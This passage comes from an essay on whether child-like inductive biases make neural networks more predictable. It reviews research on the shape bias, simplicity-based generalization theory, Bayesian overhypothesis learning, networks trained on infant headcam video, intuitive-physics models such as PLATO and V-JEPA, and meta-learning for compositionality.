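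Psychologists have challenged the comparison with babies, which is meant to support Premise 1. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, point out that newborns act to learn what effects their actions have. Between two and five months, babies start making sounds specifically to get a response from adults. Earlier walking also predicts earlier language, whereas Cusack and colleagues' theory implies that babies who start moving sooner, and so have less time for passive learning, should do worse later.

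If babies partly choose what they see and hear, a record of their data cannot fully explain what they learn, because their goals helped produce the data. The same problem would arise for a network that gathers its own data, but not for one that learns from a fixed dataset.

Children's efficiency is harder to explain without special biases. Cusack and colleagues note that babies need tens of thousands of times less data than foundation models. They list babies' innate biases among the open questions, so their theory allows for babies having some. *A promise of LLMs* raises another difficulty for premise 1, because children who regularize inconsistent speech add structure that their data do not contain, and language models often fail to do this.

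A possible compromise is to build in ways of learning but not conclusions about the world. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a system that learns by observing and by acting, with internal signals that switch it between the two. The design is inspired by humans and animals, as Lake and colleagues recommend, but it is more like Sutton's meta-methods than a shape bias.

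### When the simplest function wins

Premises 2 and 3 of the argument for data, which concern simplicity, have a mathematical version in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts with pictures of circles that vary in background, colour and size. Each feature has two possible values, which gives eight combinations. Ge, Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on one combination and the three that differ from it in a single feature. The generator then produced correct pictures of the other four.

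To see why, Ge and colleagues replaced the pictures with eight points in three-dimensional space and trained a small network to output whatever point it received. After training near four of the points, the network also copied the other four correctly. They then trained other networks to copy near the first four points and give wrong outputs near the rest. These networks also fitted the original data, but they had larger weights. The data were therefore consistent with many generalizations, and the intended one was the simplest as measured by the size of the weights.

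The theory starts from all the settings of the weights that fit the training distribution equally well. Let R(β) be the complexity of a setting β, for instance the sum of its squared weights, and let β* be the simplest setting in the group. The gap between β* and its closest rival is:

Δ = min [R(β) − R(β*)], over every other β in the group

The constant-gap condition requires Δ to be greater than zero, so every rival is more complex than β* by at least a fixed amount. The learner minimizes its training error plus a penalty, λR(β), where λ sets the weight on complexity.

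In a finite sample, a complex function may fit slightly better than β* by chance, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh this. Let ε be the most that chance is likely to shift any function's average error. Ge and colleagues set λ = 8ε/Δ, which gives β* an advantage of at least λΔ = 8ε over every other function. Chance is likely to reduce that advantage by at most 2ε, with ε coming from each function's error, so β* still has the lower penalized error.

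A small gap Δ requires a large penalty λ, which pulls the learner away from β* towards functions that are too simple. The part of the error bound that comes from this pull grows with 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it. Once the number of examples, n, is large enough, the learner's extra error outside the training data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

Ge and colleagues also cover cases in which rivals can be almost as simple as β*. Those rivals must then have almost the same weights as β*, so choosing one by mistake adds little error. Even in the slowest case the theorem allows, the extra error shrinks roughly as 1/n^0.93.

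The dax example meets neither condition. Its three rules are about equally simple, so Δ is close to zero, and they disagree about the red smooth ball. A designer could choose a measure of complexity that counts shape as simpler than colour, but that measure would itself be a shape bias.

Supporters of the data-driven view can reply that experience determines which of the possible generalizations a network favors. A network that has seen thousands of named objects may have learned that objects with the same name usually have similar shapes. It would then have acquired a child's shape bias from its data, and the two sides would disagree only about whether designers need to do anything special to produce that bias.

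The theorem has other limits as a guide to real networks. It assumes that the intended function is the simplest one, but the experiments with circles and points support this only for those tasks. It also applies to models with few parameters relative to the amount of data, although very large models inspired Ge and colleagues. And it describes the function with the best combined score, which training may not find.

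### Any strong, known bias would do

The theorem's learner is predictable because it is biased toward small sums of squared weights, a bias children don't have. Whenever the gap is large enough, this bias would make copies of a network converge on one function, even if that function gave wrong answers outside the training data.

Sceptics about human-likeness can build on this point:

1. Researchers define a child's bias by the answers children give on a test, such as choosing the object with the same shape.
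2. Many different rules give those answers on the test and different answers elsewhere.
3. A network that passes the test therefore resembles children on the test, while its behaviour on other inputs remains open.
4. Copies of a network agree if they share a strong enough bias, and an observer can forecast them by knowing what it is. Neither depends on whether children have the same bias.
5. Therefore human-likeness adds nothing to predictability by itself.

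Under Premise 2, a researcher who sees a network choose by shape cannot tell which rule it follows, which is a version of the dax problem. Critics of the usual shape-bias score for vision models make a similar complaint.

The dax example also illustrates premise 4. A learner that picked the texture rule with probability 0.98 and the shape and colour rules with probability 0.01 each would be nothing like a typical child. It would call the red smooth ball a dax only 1% of the time, so an observer who knew its bias could expect a Brier score of about 0.01, compared with 0.21 for the learner that copies the imaginary children's 70:20:10 split.

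Lake and colleagues accept that researchers can reasonably develop AI without imitating people. They quote a remark from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers "stopped imitating birds" and studied aerodynamics. The comparison suits the sceptics, because engineers predict an aeroplane's behaviour from aerodynamics, not from its resemblance to a bird.

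The best reply is that some biases are much easier to know than others. Most people who use an AI model will never study its training, but they may already be able to guess what a human-like learner will do. They would have to learn what to expect from a model biased towards texture or small weights. Human-like biases would then make models more predictable in practice, even though any known bias would be enough in principle.

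That reply depends on people's intuitions being right. If a network chooses by shape for reasons unlike a child's, its success on familiar tests could make people overconfident. Its failures might then surprise them more than those of a network they had always thought strange.

### Where the evidence could decide

The three views lead to different expectations on six factual questions.

| Question | Shared biases make networks foreseeable | Varied data and simplicity are enough | The biases bring only resemblance |
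|---|---|---|---|
| Where do children's biases come from? | Either origin is acceptable | Mostly from experience | Either origin is acceptable |
| Can designers give them to networks? | Yes, and they carry over to new tasks | Yes, through ordinary varied data | Yes, but mainly on similar tests |
| Do they make networks more robust, meaning more accurate on altered inputs? | Usually | Only as far as better data would | Not reliably |
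| Do training runs agree more? | Yes | Varied data can do as much | Any equally strong bias can do as much |
| Can people forecast and steer the networks better? | Yes, using their own intuitions | Yes, by studying the data | No better than with any other known bias |
| Do the benefits reach beyond perception and words? | Yes, if human-likeness carries over | As far as the data reach | There is no reason to expect it |

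Several of these results fit more than one view. A network with a shape bias might become more robust because of the bias or because of the varied training images that produced the bias. Closer agreement between training runs could come from any strong bias, whether or not infants have it.

The clearest test would train two networks on equally varied data, one with a bias that children have and the other with an equally strong bias that children lack. People would predict how each network handles new inputs, first by intuition and then after learning what its bias is. If their intuitive predictions were better for the child-like network, that would support the argument from shared biases. If the difference disappeared once people knew both biases, the advantage would come from what people already know, not from anything special about how children generalize.

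## Whether the biases must be built in or are learned from experience

An observer can identify a bias that designers build into a network from its design, before training starts. To predict a bias that the network learns, the observer also has to know what the data contain and how the network learns from them. A learned bias may change when the data change, which makes it harder to guarantee but also lets designers influence the network by choosing its training data.

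Psychologists have built a mathematical model of how a learner could acquire the shape bias, and they have taught the bias to toddlers in an experiment.

### How a learner could discover that shape matters

An overhypothesis is a generalization about generalizations. For example, "things with the same name have the same shape" generalizes over claims about single kinds of things, such as "balls are round." *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) showed how a learner could acquire an overhypothesis from examples.

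Suppose that objects come in ten shapes. In the model, each noun k has a list of ten probabilities, θ_k, one for each shape that a thing with that name might have. "Ball" puts almost all the probability on one shape, while "toy" spreads it over many. The learner assumes that the lists for all nouns come from the same Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over such lists:

θ_k ~ Dirichlet(αβ)

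The base distribution, β, gives the overall frequency of each shape across all nouns. The concentration, α, controls how closely each noun follows those overall frequencies. If α is small, almost every noun has one dominant shape. If α is large, every noun covers roughly the same mixture of shapes, so shape is a poor guide to names.

Now the learner sees one dax, which has shape v. The probability that the next dax has the same shape is:

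p(same shape) = (1 + αβ_v) / (1 + α)

The learner's prior has the same effect as having already seen α imaginary daxes, of which αβ_v had shape v. The real dax adds one to the top and bottom of the fraction. If the ten shapes are equally common, β_v is 0.1. With α = 0.1, the probability that another dax has shape v is 1.01/1.1, or about 0.92. With α = 10, it is 2/11, or about 0.18, which is not much higher than the 0.10 before the learner saw any dax.

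The learner does not know α at first but can infer it from other nouns. Suppose that α is either 0.1 or 10 and that the learner considers both equally likely. Two examples of a noun have the same shape with probability 0.92 if α is 0.1 and 0.18 if α is 10, so after the learner sees one such match, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of 0.1. After three nouns like this, the odds are about 129 to 1. A noun whose two examples differ in shape would divide the odds by ten.

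Those three nouns change how the learner extends a new word. Before seeing them, it would have given a second dax a 0.55 probability of matching the first in shape, the average of 0.92 and 0.18. After seeing them, it gives a probability of 0.91. A learner that considered many values of α would usually need more evidence, but it would learn in the same way.

The learner can also estimate a separate α for colour. If the two examples of each noun had different colours, the odds would favour α = 10 for colour by 1,000 to 1. After seeing one blue fuzzy ball called a dax, this learner would give the next dax a 0.91 probability of being a ball but only 0.18 of being blue. Preferences like those of the imaginary children in the dax example could therefore come from experience. If names in the learner's world followed texture, the same learner would acquire a texture bias.

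An observer who knows the nouns the learner has seen can do this calculation too. A learned bias can therefore be as predictable as a built-in one, as long as the observer knows both the data and the learning rule.

The learner still needs some biases at the start. It has to separate shape from colour and texture, and assume that what it learns about some nouns applies to others. Kemp and colleagues accept that some overhypotheses must be innate and offer their model to explain how learners acquire the rest. The counting argument by Ebtekar and colleagues also supports the need for some starting biases. Kemp and colleagues also modelled how a learner could group categories into larger kinds, such as objects and substances. Such a learner could generalize the word "cup" by shape and "sand" by material, as children do.

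### Toddlers and networks that learned to use shape

In 2002, Smith and colleagues tested whether learning names can cause a shape bias. Over eight weeks, they taught 17-month-olds, whose shape bias is only starting to grow, names for categories whose members shared a shape. According to Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, the children then preferred shape when they met completely new objects. They learned the individual categories first and the general pattern later.

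The experiment is evidence that children can learn the shape bias. It also shows that the bias can be steered, since the researchers chose what the children learned and the children's generalization changed as intended. It does not show that the ability to find such patterns is also learned.

Neural networks can learn similar patterns. Cacioli describes an early network by Samuelson that captured the regular relations between names and shapes. A later one by Colunga and Smith, which Cacioli also describes, added grammar and the difference between objects and substances. In 2018, Feinman and Lake reported that small neural networks acquired a shape bias through training.

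Cacioli tested whether a language model could do the same just by predicting the next word. Cacioli trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on text made largely of invented words. A typical sentence was "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." Here "mundi" named a shape, and it stayed the same for every blicket while the colour and texture words varied. The text covered 32 nouns, each with 12 to 16 examples.

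Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and the analysis before training any model. The study used eight versions of the text, three model sizes and five random seeds, for a total of 120 runs.

The models always chose a trained noun's own shape over another shape. On nouns not seen in training, models trained on the main version of the text were right 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cacioli concludes that the models memorized the examples without learning the overhypothesis.

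The result on new nouns cannot support that conclusion, because the models had to predict the particular shape of objects named by a noun they had never seen. In the model by Kemp and colleagues, a learner that has seen no examples of a noun gives each shape its base probability, β_v, whatever the value of α. Even a perfect learner would therefore score 50%. A child who knows that things with the same name share a shape cannot say what shape a "zull" is before seeing one.

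As an ideal-observer check, Cacioli also applied the model by Kemp and colleagues to the same texts. The model estimated α at 0.005 for the main text and 0.78 for a version in which the consistent feature changed from noun to noun, so the main text did contain the pattern. With ten equally common shapes, an α of 0.005 would make a learner 99.6% confident about a new noun's shape after one example. But the check measured only the pattern in the text and does not show that an ideal observer could have passed the main test.

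A smaller experiment was fairer because it gave the models one example. Cacioli put a sentence describing a zull before a question about the shape of a zull. The correct shape's average rank among the possible answers improved from 5.65 to 4.28. An ideal learner would have ranked it first. However, the rank improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models apparently became more likely to repeat a word they had just read, whichever noun it described. This result is better evidence that they had not learned the overhypothesis.

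The feature-swap test helps to explain what the models had learned instead. Cacioli trained models on a text with two groups of nouns. Nouns in one group had a consistent shape and nouns in the other had a consistent texture. The sentence frame, meaning the wording around a noun, indicated its group. On the texture group, the models were right 98% to 100% of the time when given the frame, but only 14% to 24% of the time when given the noun alone, which is far below chance.

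Cacioli suggests that the models may have learned which answers go with which frames, or may have picked up a general preference for shape words from the first group. In both cases, they did not use the noun itself to determine which feature mattered. An observer who knew this could have predicted the errors, but one who had seen only the near-perfect scores would have expected the models to succeed with the noun alone.

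The experiment has other limits. Its largest model had 25.6 million parameters (adjustable weights), which is tiny by current standards. Cacioli doubts that larger models would do better, because scores did not rise with size, but the largest model was less than eight times the size of the smallest. The text was also very repetitive, which may have encouraged the models to rely on sentence frames.

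Another problem was that training had never adjusted the models' internal codes for the new nouns, so the models treated all these nouns almost identically. This stopped when Cacioli gave the new nouns the codes of trained ones. Children, by contrast, can tell new words apart when they hear them.

The study shows that a pattern can be present in the data without a network learning to use it. Cacioli suggests that meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning tasks, could teach a network to use such patterns when ordinary text prediction, as here, does not.

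### Learning from a child's own experience

The texts in that experiment were much simpler than anything a child hears or sees. Other researchers have trained networks on recordings of children's lives to find out how much networks can learn from the data alone.

In a 2024 study, Orhan and Lake trained standard vision networks on video from head-mounted cameras, without names or category labels. Three children had worn the cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of about 6 and 31 months. On later tests, such as classifying images, the networks performed about 70% as well as networks trained in the same way on ImageNet, a large collection of clear photographs. Yuan, in *Beyond learnability*, sees this as a challenge to the view that children need innate constraints to learn to recognize objects.

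These networks received no category labels, but they did have some built-in biases, because the training procedure favoured some generalizations over others. Yuan stresses the role of data augmentation, in which researchers create altered copies of an image and train the network to treat them as the same thing. One of Orhan and Lake's methods changed the colours of the copies, which teaches a network that colour matters less than other features.

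Networks trained on the children's video also focused less on objects and more on the background than those trained on photographs, so anyone who expected a child's view to produce a child's focus on objects would have been wrong. The results measure accuracy after further training with labels, so they cannot show whether the networks would apply a new name to other objects of the same shape after one example.

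Another network learned from both the images and the speech in one child's headcam recordings. It identified objects 62% of the time, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. It had learned to link pictures with words such as "ball" and "car", which is closer to remembering trained nouns than to having a general rule for new ones.

The way examples are distributed can matter as much as their number. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) studied head-camera images of 87 mealtimes from 14 babies aged 7 to 11 months. For each baby, they counted how often each individual object appeared in eight categories, such as cups and chairs. Babies mostly saw the same few objects in a category, but from many angles. On average, the most common object accounted for 48% of a category's appearances,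 and the top three for 78%.

Ramirez and colleagues then built small training sets of about 3,600 computer-generated images. Some sets had many views of one object in each category and fewer views of the others, while the rest showed all the objects equally often. Networks trained on the uneven sets were better at recognizing new objects. Because the networks' design and the number of images were the same, the difference came from the mix of examples, and someone who knew only the design would not have predicted it.

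Yuan suggests that babies' blurry vision may also help them learn the overall structure of objects. The "developmental visual diet", a training method for vision models, is based on a similar idea.

In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) use a much denser set of recordings. They recorded 15 families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day over roughly the first 1,000 days of a child's life, and have trained networks on the data from eight of the children. Each network started with random weights and trained on the speech around one child in its original order. At the end of each simulated day, it trained again on samples of speech from earlier days, to roughly imitate how the brain may replay memories during sleep.

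The networks learned to distinguish an average of 37.5 of the 39 speech sounds of English and acquired thousands of words. A word counted as acquired if a network could reliably predict its sounds in context. This criterion does not require learning the word's meaning, so the study cannot test the shape bias or mutual exclusivity.

Raviv and colleagues repeated the training with less speech for one child, whom they call Coral. With 10% of the daily recordings, the network learned none of the 649 words on a standard vocabulary list by 24 months. With 30% it learned 80, and with 70% it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all the recordings. Extrapolating from the two smaller amounts would have greatly underestimated how many words the network learned with all the recordings. The network also learned poorly when it was trained on each day's speech only one to five times, and it needed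 about 25 to 30 exposures to do well.

Raviv and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the amount of replay and the frequency of weight updates separately for each child. Each network's vocabulary growth then matched that of the child it was based on to within 22 days on average. This figure therefore measures how well they could fit the children's development afterwards, not how well they could have predicted it. They also replaced the original recordings with clean synthetic speech made from transcripts, which removed much of the noise that children have to deal with.

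The study supports the view that everyday speech contains enough structure for a learner to find sounds and words without already knowing any language. But the researchers built in a useful order of learning, sounds before words, and the result depended heavily on replay.

### Expectations about objects

Because expectations about solid objects appear so early in infants, they are a natural candidate to build into a network. Researchers have tried both building them in and having networks learn them, and they test the results much as psychologists test babies. They show a network a physically possible video and a matching impossible one. The network passes if its prediction error, which researchers call its surprise, is higher for the impossible video.

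In 2022 DeepMind researchers took the first approach with a network called PLATO. It received each video already divided into objects, with each object tracked from frame to frame. It learned how objects move and affect one another from up to 300,000 simulated videos. For comparison, the researchers trained a similar network that represented each scene as a whole. The table shows each network's average accuracy over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

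| What the network should expect | PLATO | Similar network without separate objects |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% (3) | 71% (15) |
| Moving objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% (2) | 69% (20) |
| Hidden objects go on existing | 68% (4) | 51% (2) |
| Solid objects do not pass through one another | 72% (6) | 50% (4) |
| Objects keep properties such as their shape | 66% (2) | 49% (12) |

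PLATO had a higher average on all five tests, and on three of them its scores also varied much less between runs. On inertia, for instance, the two networks had similar averages, but the scores of the network without separate objects varied so much that an observer could hardly have predicted whether a particular copy would succeed. On hidden and solid objects, the comparison network's scores varied little, but only because nearly all were close to chance.

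This is some of the most direct evidence that building in a bias can make a network more predictable. It comes from only five runs of each network, though, and two runs with the same score may still have made different mistakes.

PLATO also generalized beyond its training videos. The researchers tested it on another team's videos, which included versions of the drawbridge experiment that Baillargeon and colleagues had used with babies. Without further training, PLATO scored 97% on one version and 79% on the other. But PLATO needed training as well as built-in objects. It showed no such expectations before it had learned from videos, though the equivalent of 28 hours was enough to produce them.

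In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) study V-JEPA, a network from Meta that has no built-in knowledge of objects. It trains on ordinary videos by predicting an abstract summary of the hidden parts rather than their exact pixels. When shown pairs of videos from the IntPhys benchmark, it picked out the physically impossible one 98% of the time. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire an intuitive understanding of physics without hardwired knowledge of objects.

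The design still matters, because a comparable network that predicted pixels did little better than untrained networks. Predicting summaries makes V-JEPA more likely to leave out details that it cannot predict. This is a built-in bias, even though it is not specifically about objects.

V-JEPA's success was also uneven. It scored 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, even though the researchers chose the length of preceding video that gave each method its best score. In a more detailed comparison, it did not reliably beat untrained networks on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that its training videos may have contained too few interactions between objects. V-JEPA's success on tests of whether hidden objects go on existing was therefore a poor guide to its performance on solidity, although babies expect objects both to go on existing and to be solid.

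The content of V-JEPA's training videos seems to have mattered more than the amount. A version trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, was close to chance on IntPhys. Another version, trained on just 128 hours of tutorial videos, scored above 70% on every property tested.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of head-camera video from a child's point of view, the same kind of video that Orhan and Lake used. They tested it on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with moving cameras, natural obstructions and more realistic lighting. It scored 50%, which is chance. A larger V-JEPA network trained on over 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, while people score about 96%. Those 472 hours equal only about 39 days of waking life and lack the touch and movement that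 accompany a child's vision, so more complete data might help. Still, these scores are a reason not to predict a network's behaviour from its success on one benchmark.

A network can also pass such a test for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested a V-JEPA network partway through its training on babies' head-camera video, using 150 pairs of videos from the benchmark DeepMind created for PLATO. They marked exactly where and when each impossible event became visible, then compared the network's surprise at those places and times with its average surprise over everything it had to predict, including the impossible event.

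The two measures gave different results on 28.7% of the pairs. The usual average counted 66 pairs as correct, but in 19 of them the network's surprise was lower at the impossible event itself than at the matching part of the possible video. Differences elsewhere in the videos made the average correct for those 19. Critics of infant looking-time experiments have raised a similar problem. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, including pairs that were wrong by both measures.

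Xu and Cai also roughly compare V-JEPA networks with PLATO on PLATO's benchmark. All four V-JEPA networks they tested scored below 50% on inertia, while PLATO scored 73%. PLATO had a large advantage because it had trained on similar simulated scenes, while the V-JEPA networks had trained on real video. The gap therefore does not measure what built-in objects contribute. The comparison within the PLATO study is more reliable because both networks trained on the same videos.

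### Supplying a concept or a way of learning

Designers can also supply a single concept and let the network learn how to use it. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) tries this with the distinction between living and non-living things. Babies who see a hand reach for one of two toys expect it to reach for the same toy again, even after the toys change places. They do not attribute goals to inanimate objects in this way.

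Treger and Ullman showed networks short sequences in which an actor moved towards one of two objects, which then swapped places. A person or animal would follow the object, while a suitcase or book would return to the same location. One network received a label indicating whether the actor was animate, while the other had no label but could in principle have inferred this from each actor's behaviour. The labels had no meaning at the start, so the first network still had to learn how they related to movement.

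With 320 training examples, the network with labels was right every time on new target objects, while the network without labels was right about 80% of the time. Four times as much data raised the latter's score to only 87%. The researchers then retrained both networks on sequences with new actors. Each sequence included one earlier example of the actor's behavior, which was enough to work out the answer. The network with labels again reached 100%, compared with 65% for the other.

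The label made the first network's behaviour easy to foresee. It also gave designers a simple way to steer the network, since changing the label should change the prediction. But the task had only two kinds of behaviour, and the label distinguished them perfectly. In more realistic settings, someone would have to decide how to label a robot or a car, and the accuracy of the network's predictions would depend on that choice.

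A more general option is to build in a way of learning. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a video frame from a random 10% of its patches and a complete earlier frame. The earlier frame shows what everything looks like, so the visible patches of the new frame mainly help the network work out what has moved. This training encourages the network to separate how things look from how they move, without a built-in concept of objects.

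The researchers can then find an object by moving one small patch of the picture and checking which other parts the network predicts will move with it. If the patch is on a cup, the rest of the cup should move while the table stays still. The network learned from data which things move together, but the researchers designed the method for extracting that information. Aw and colleagues describe this as a compromise between Sutton's reliance on general learning methods and the view that babies start with rich knowledge of the world.

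One version, trained on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, came close to 100% on nearly all parts of a test of simple physical interactions, such as what happens to an object when a hand pushes it. A V-JEPA network trained on the same recordings did not, although one trained on much more varied video did. But the test covers only very short events and does not check whether the network predicts that hidden objects continue to exist.

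The results also depended little on the choice of recordings. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tests, and showing that child's recordings in roughly chronological order made little difference. But performance fell substantially when Aw and colleagues hid equal proportions of both frames during training. For this network, an observer would have learned more about the results from the training method than from which child wore the camera.

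## Training networks to share children's biases about words and rules

Cacioli suggested meta-learning as a remedy for the small language models' failure. In meta-learning, a network trains on small learning tasks, and designers choose its bias by choosing those tasks. They also know exactly what the network has practised, which should help them predict what it will do on other tasks.

The two main methods, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) and prior distillation, get their training tasks from different sources. MLC trains a network to work out thousands of tiny invented languages from examples. Prior distillation generates its tasks from a mathematical description of the bias.

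### An invented language to work out

Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks do not explain it, since a network that handles one of the sentences might fail on the other. Systematicity would make a learner easier to predict, because its answer to a new sentence would follow from how it handles the sentence's parts.

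In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) designed MLC to make standard networks systematic. Each training task, or episode, has its own language, which turns made-up words into rows of coloured circles. Four words stand for single colours. Three others are functions, which repeat or rearrange the colours of the words around them. The network reads some study examples and then answers queries in the same language. The table shows a shortened episode, based on the language Lake and Baroni also used to test people.

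| | Words | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Study example | dax | red |
| Study example | wif | green |
| Study example | lug | blue |
| Study example | zup | yellow |
| Study example | dax fep | red red red |
| Study example | wif blicket dax | green red green |
| Study example | dax kiki lug | blue red |
| Query | zup fep | ? |
| Query | wif blicket dax kiki lug | ? |

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so the first answer is yellow yellow yellow, although no study example combines "zup" with another word. "Blicket" puts the colour on its right between two copies of the colour on its left, so "wif blicket dax" in the second query gives green red green. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so the blue from "lug" moves to the front and the second answer is blue green red green. A full episode has 14 study examples, and in this language some of them show that "kiki" applies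 last.

MLC joins the query and the study examples into one string and feeds it to a small transformer, which produces the colours one at a time. Training adjusts the weights to make the target answer more probable. In the next episode "dax" may mean blue or be a function, so memorizing its meaning doesn't help. The weights stay fixed after training on 100,000 such episodes, so the network can then learn another language only from the study examples in its input.

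Lake and Baroni also wanted the network to make the mistakes people make. Some people gave one colour for each word, as if the language had no functions, and some mixed up the two inputs of a function. So for 20% of the training queries, the target answer came from a procedure that imitated these mistakes.

### How closely the network matched people

Twenty-five people learned the test language and answered 80.7% of queries correctly. The MLC network answered 82.4% correctly when it sampled answers according to their probability. On queries that needed longer answers than any study example, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. A network of the same design trained only on the 14 study examples got every query wrong in all ten runs. The MLC figures come from the most systematic run, so they do not show how well a typical run would do.

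The network's mistakes matched people's less well. Answers with one colour per word made up 24.4% of people's mistakes but 56.3% of the network's. During training, a coin flip decided which kind of mistake the network would imitate, so about half of the mistakes it practised were of this kind. Someone who knew the training procedure would have predicted the network's mistakes better than someone who knew only how people behave.

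Within this narrow task, MLC made the network steerable, in that changing its training changed its behaviour in the intended direction. Lake and Baroni scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to people's answers, so a score closer to zero means a better match. A network trained only on correct answers scored −497, compared with −358 for one also trained on mistakes.

MLC also did well on parts of two standard benchmarks. In SCAN, a network translates commands into sequences of actions. In one SCAN test, the training data includes "jump" only on its own, and the network must then translate commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer got 99.27% of these wrong with ordinary training and 0.22% wrong with MLC. But MLC failed completely on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than those in training, and on new sentence structures in the other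 benchmark, COGS.

Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC works when a new episode resembles the practised ones, even if the queries are new. This implies that MLC should succeed within the range of its training tasks but can't be relied on outside it.

### Forecasting from the practice tasks

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the MLC transformer and tested this range in detail. The transformer correctly answered 95.2% of new queries in 200 new languages. Of those languages, 178 were new only in their vocabulary, because their combination of rule forms had already occurred in training. An earlier analysis by Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, counted 179.

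Willkomm and colleagues then systematically varied the queries and rules. In the table, the function f reverses the order of its two inputs, and g keeps it.

| Test | Did training cover it? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| New words and colours, mostly familiar rules | Yes | 95% |
| Two familiar halves of a rule in a new pairing | Each half | 95% |
| Queries of eight words | Yes, this was the maximum | 65% |
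| Queries of nine words | No | 16% |
| Answers longer than eight colours | No | almost none |
| f applied three times | Yes | 100% |
| f, g and f applied in turn | Each rule form, and queries of this length | 0% |

The failures outside the range were mostly foreseeable. No training answer had more than eight colours, and the network learned to stop there. Even when Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight colours of a longer answer, the network ended the answer with a probability of at least 0.98. Every basic word in training stood for exactly one colour. In one test, the study examples together implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. The network reproduced all of those examples but gave a single colour for "dax" alone.

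Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found a similar limit in functions that repeat a colour. Lake and Baroni's network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, the range in its training, but could not learn to repeat it nine times or give it just once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training covered shorter and longer rules.

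They expect people to fill this gap easily, but did not test anyone. If they are right, human intuition would have been a poor guide to this network's behaviour, and a list of the lengths it was trained on would have been a better one.

Such a list would not have been enough to predict the result in the last row of the table. The study examples demonstrated both functions, and the network reproduced every example. When Willkomm and colleagues asked separately for the inner part of the query and for the final step with the inner answer filled in, the network got both right 98.8% of the time. A forecaster who saw this and gave the network a 0.98 chance of success on the whole query would have had a Brier score of 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1.

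About three-quarters of the training queries applied no more than one function, so an observer might have expected the network to make errors with three. But the same reasoning would have predicted errors when f was applied three times, which the network handled perfectly. Its errors are easy to predict once someone has found them, because in about 80% of cases it answered as if all three functions had been f.

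Other failures depended on details that should not matter. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 random queries in the test language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of them, always wrong on 25, and right for only some assignments on the other 24. One word appeared in the study examples only on its own. On a query that the researchers examined closely, accuracy was 62% when that word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. Training had paired words and colours at random, so the design of the tasks gave no reason to expect yellow to be harder.

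More study examples did not reliably correct the network either. Willkomm and colleagues trained one version with 15 study examples per episode. Its accuracy on new queries fell from 88% to 41% when they gave it 40 study examples at test instead of 25. A designer who tried to steer this network by showing it more examples could make it less accurate.

All of these networks are tiny; the original has about 1.4 million weights. Doubling the network's width from 128 to 256 raised its benchmark accuracy by only about two percentage points, so the remaining errors do not seem to come from a lack of capacity. More varied training might widen the range in which MLC succeeds. Willkomm and colleagues leave open whether it would remove the failure to combine functions or only move it to other combinations.

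### Turning a prior into starting weights

MLC specifies a bias only indirectly, through examples of the desired behaviour. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) start with an explicit prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They build such rules from a short list of operations, such as joining two pieces, choosing between them or repeating one. Languages that need few operations get a high prior probability, so the intended bias is towards rules that are simple in this sense.

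The next step is to draw 25,000 languages from the prior and sample strings from each. A network then trains on these languages through a procedure called model-agnostic meta-learning, which searches for good starting weights. In episode i, the procedure copies the current starting weights, M_i, and trains the copy on strings from one language. This gives new weights, M_i′. It then measures the copy's error, L, on other strings from the same language and adjusts the original weights:

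M_(i+1) = M_i − γ ∇L(M_i′)

The gradient, ∇L, is the direction in which a small change to the starting weights would most increase the trained copy's error. Subtracting it moves the starting weights the other way, by an amount that γ controls, so a fresh copy would learn that language slightly better. If meta-training works, a network that starts from the final weights needs only a few examples to learn any language favoured by the prior.

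Unlike MLC, this method lets the network change its weights when it is given a new language, so it can go on to learn English. McCoy and Griffiths used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, because the method worked less well with transformers.

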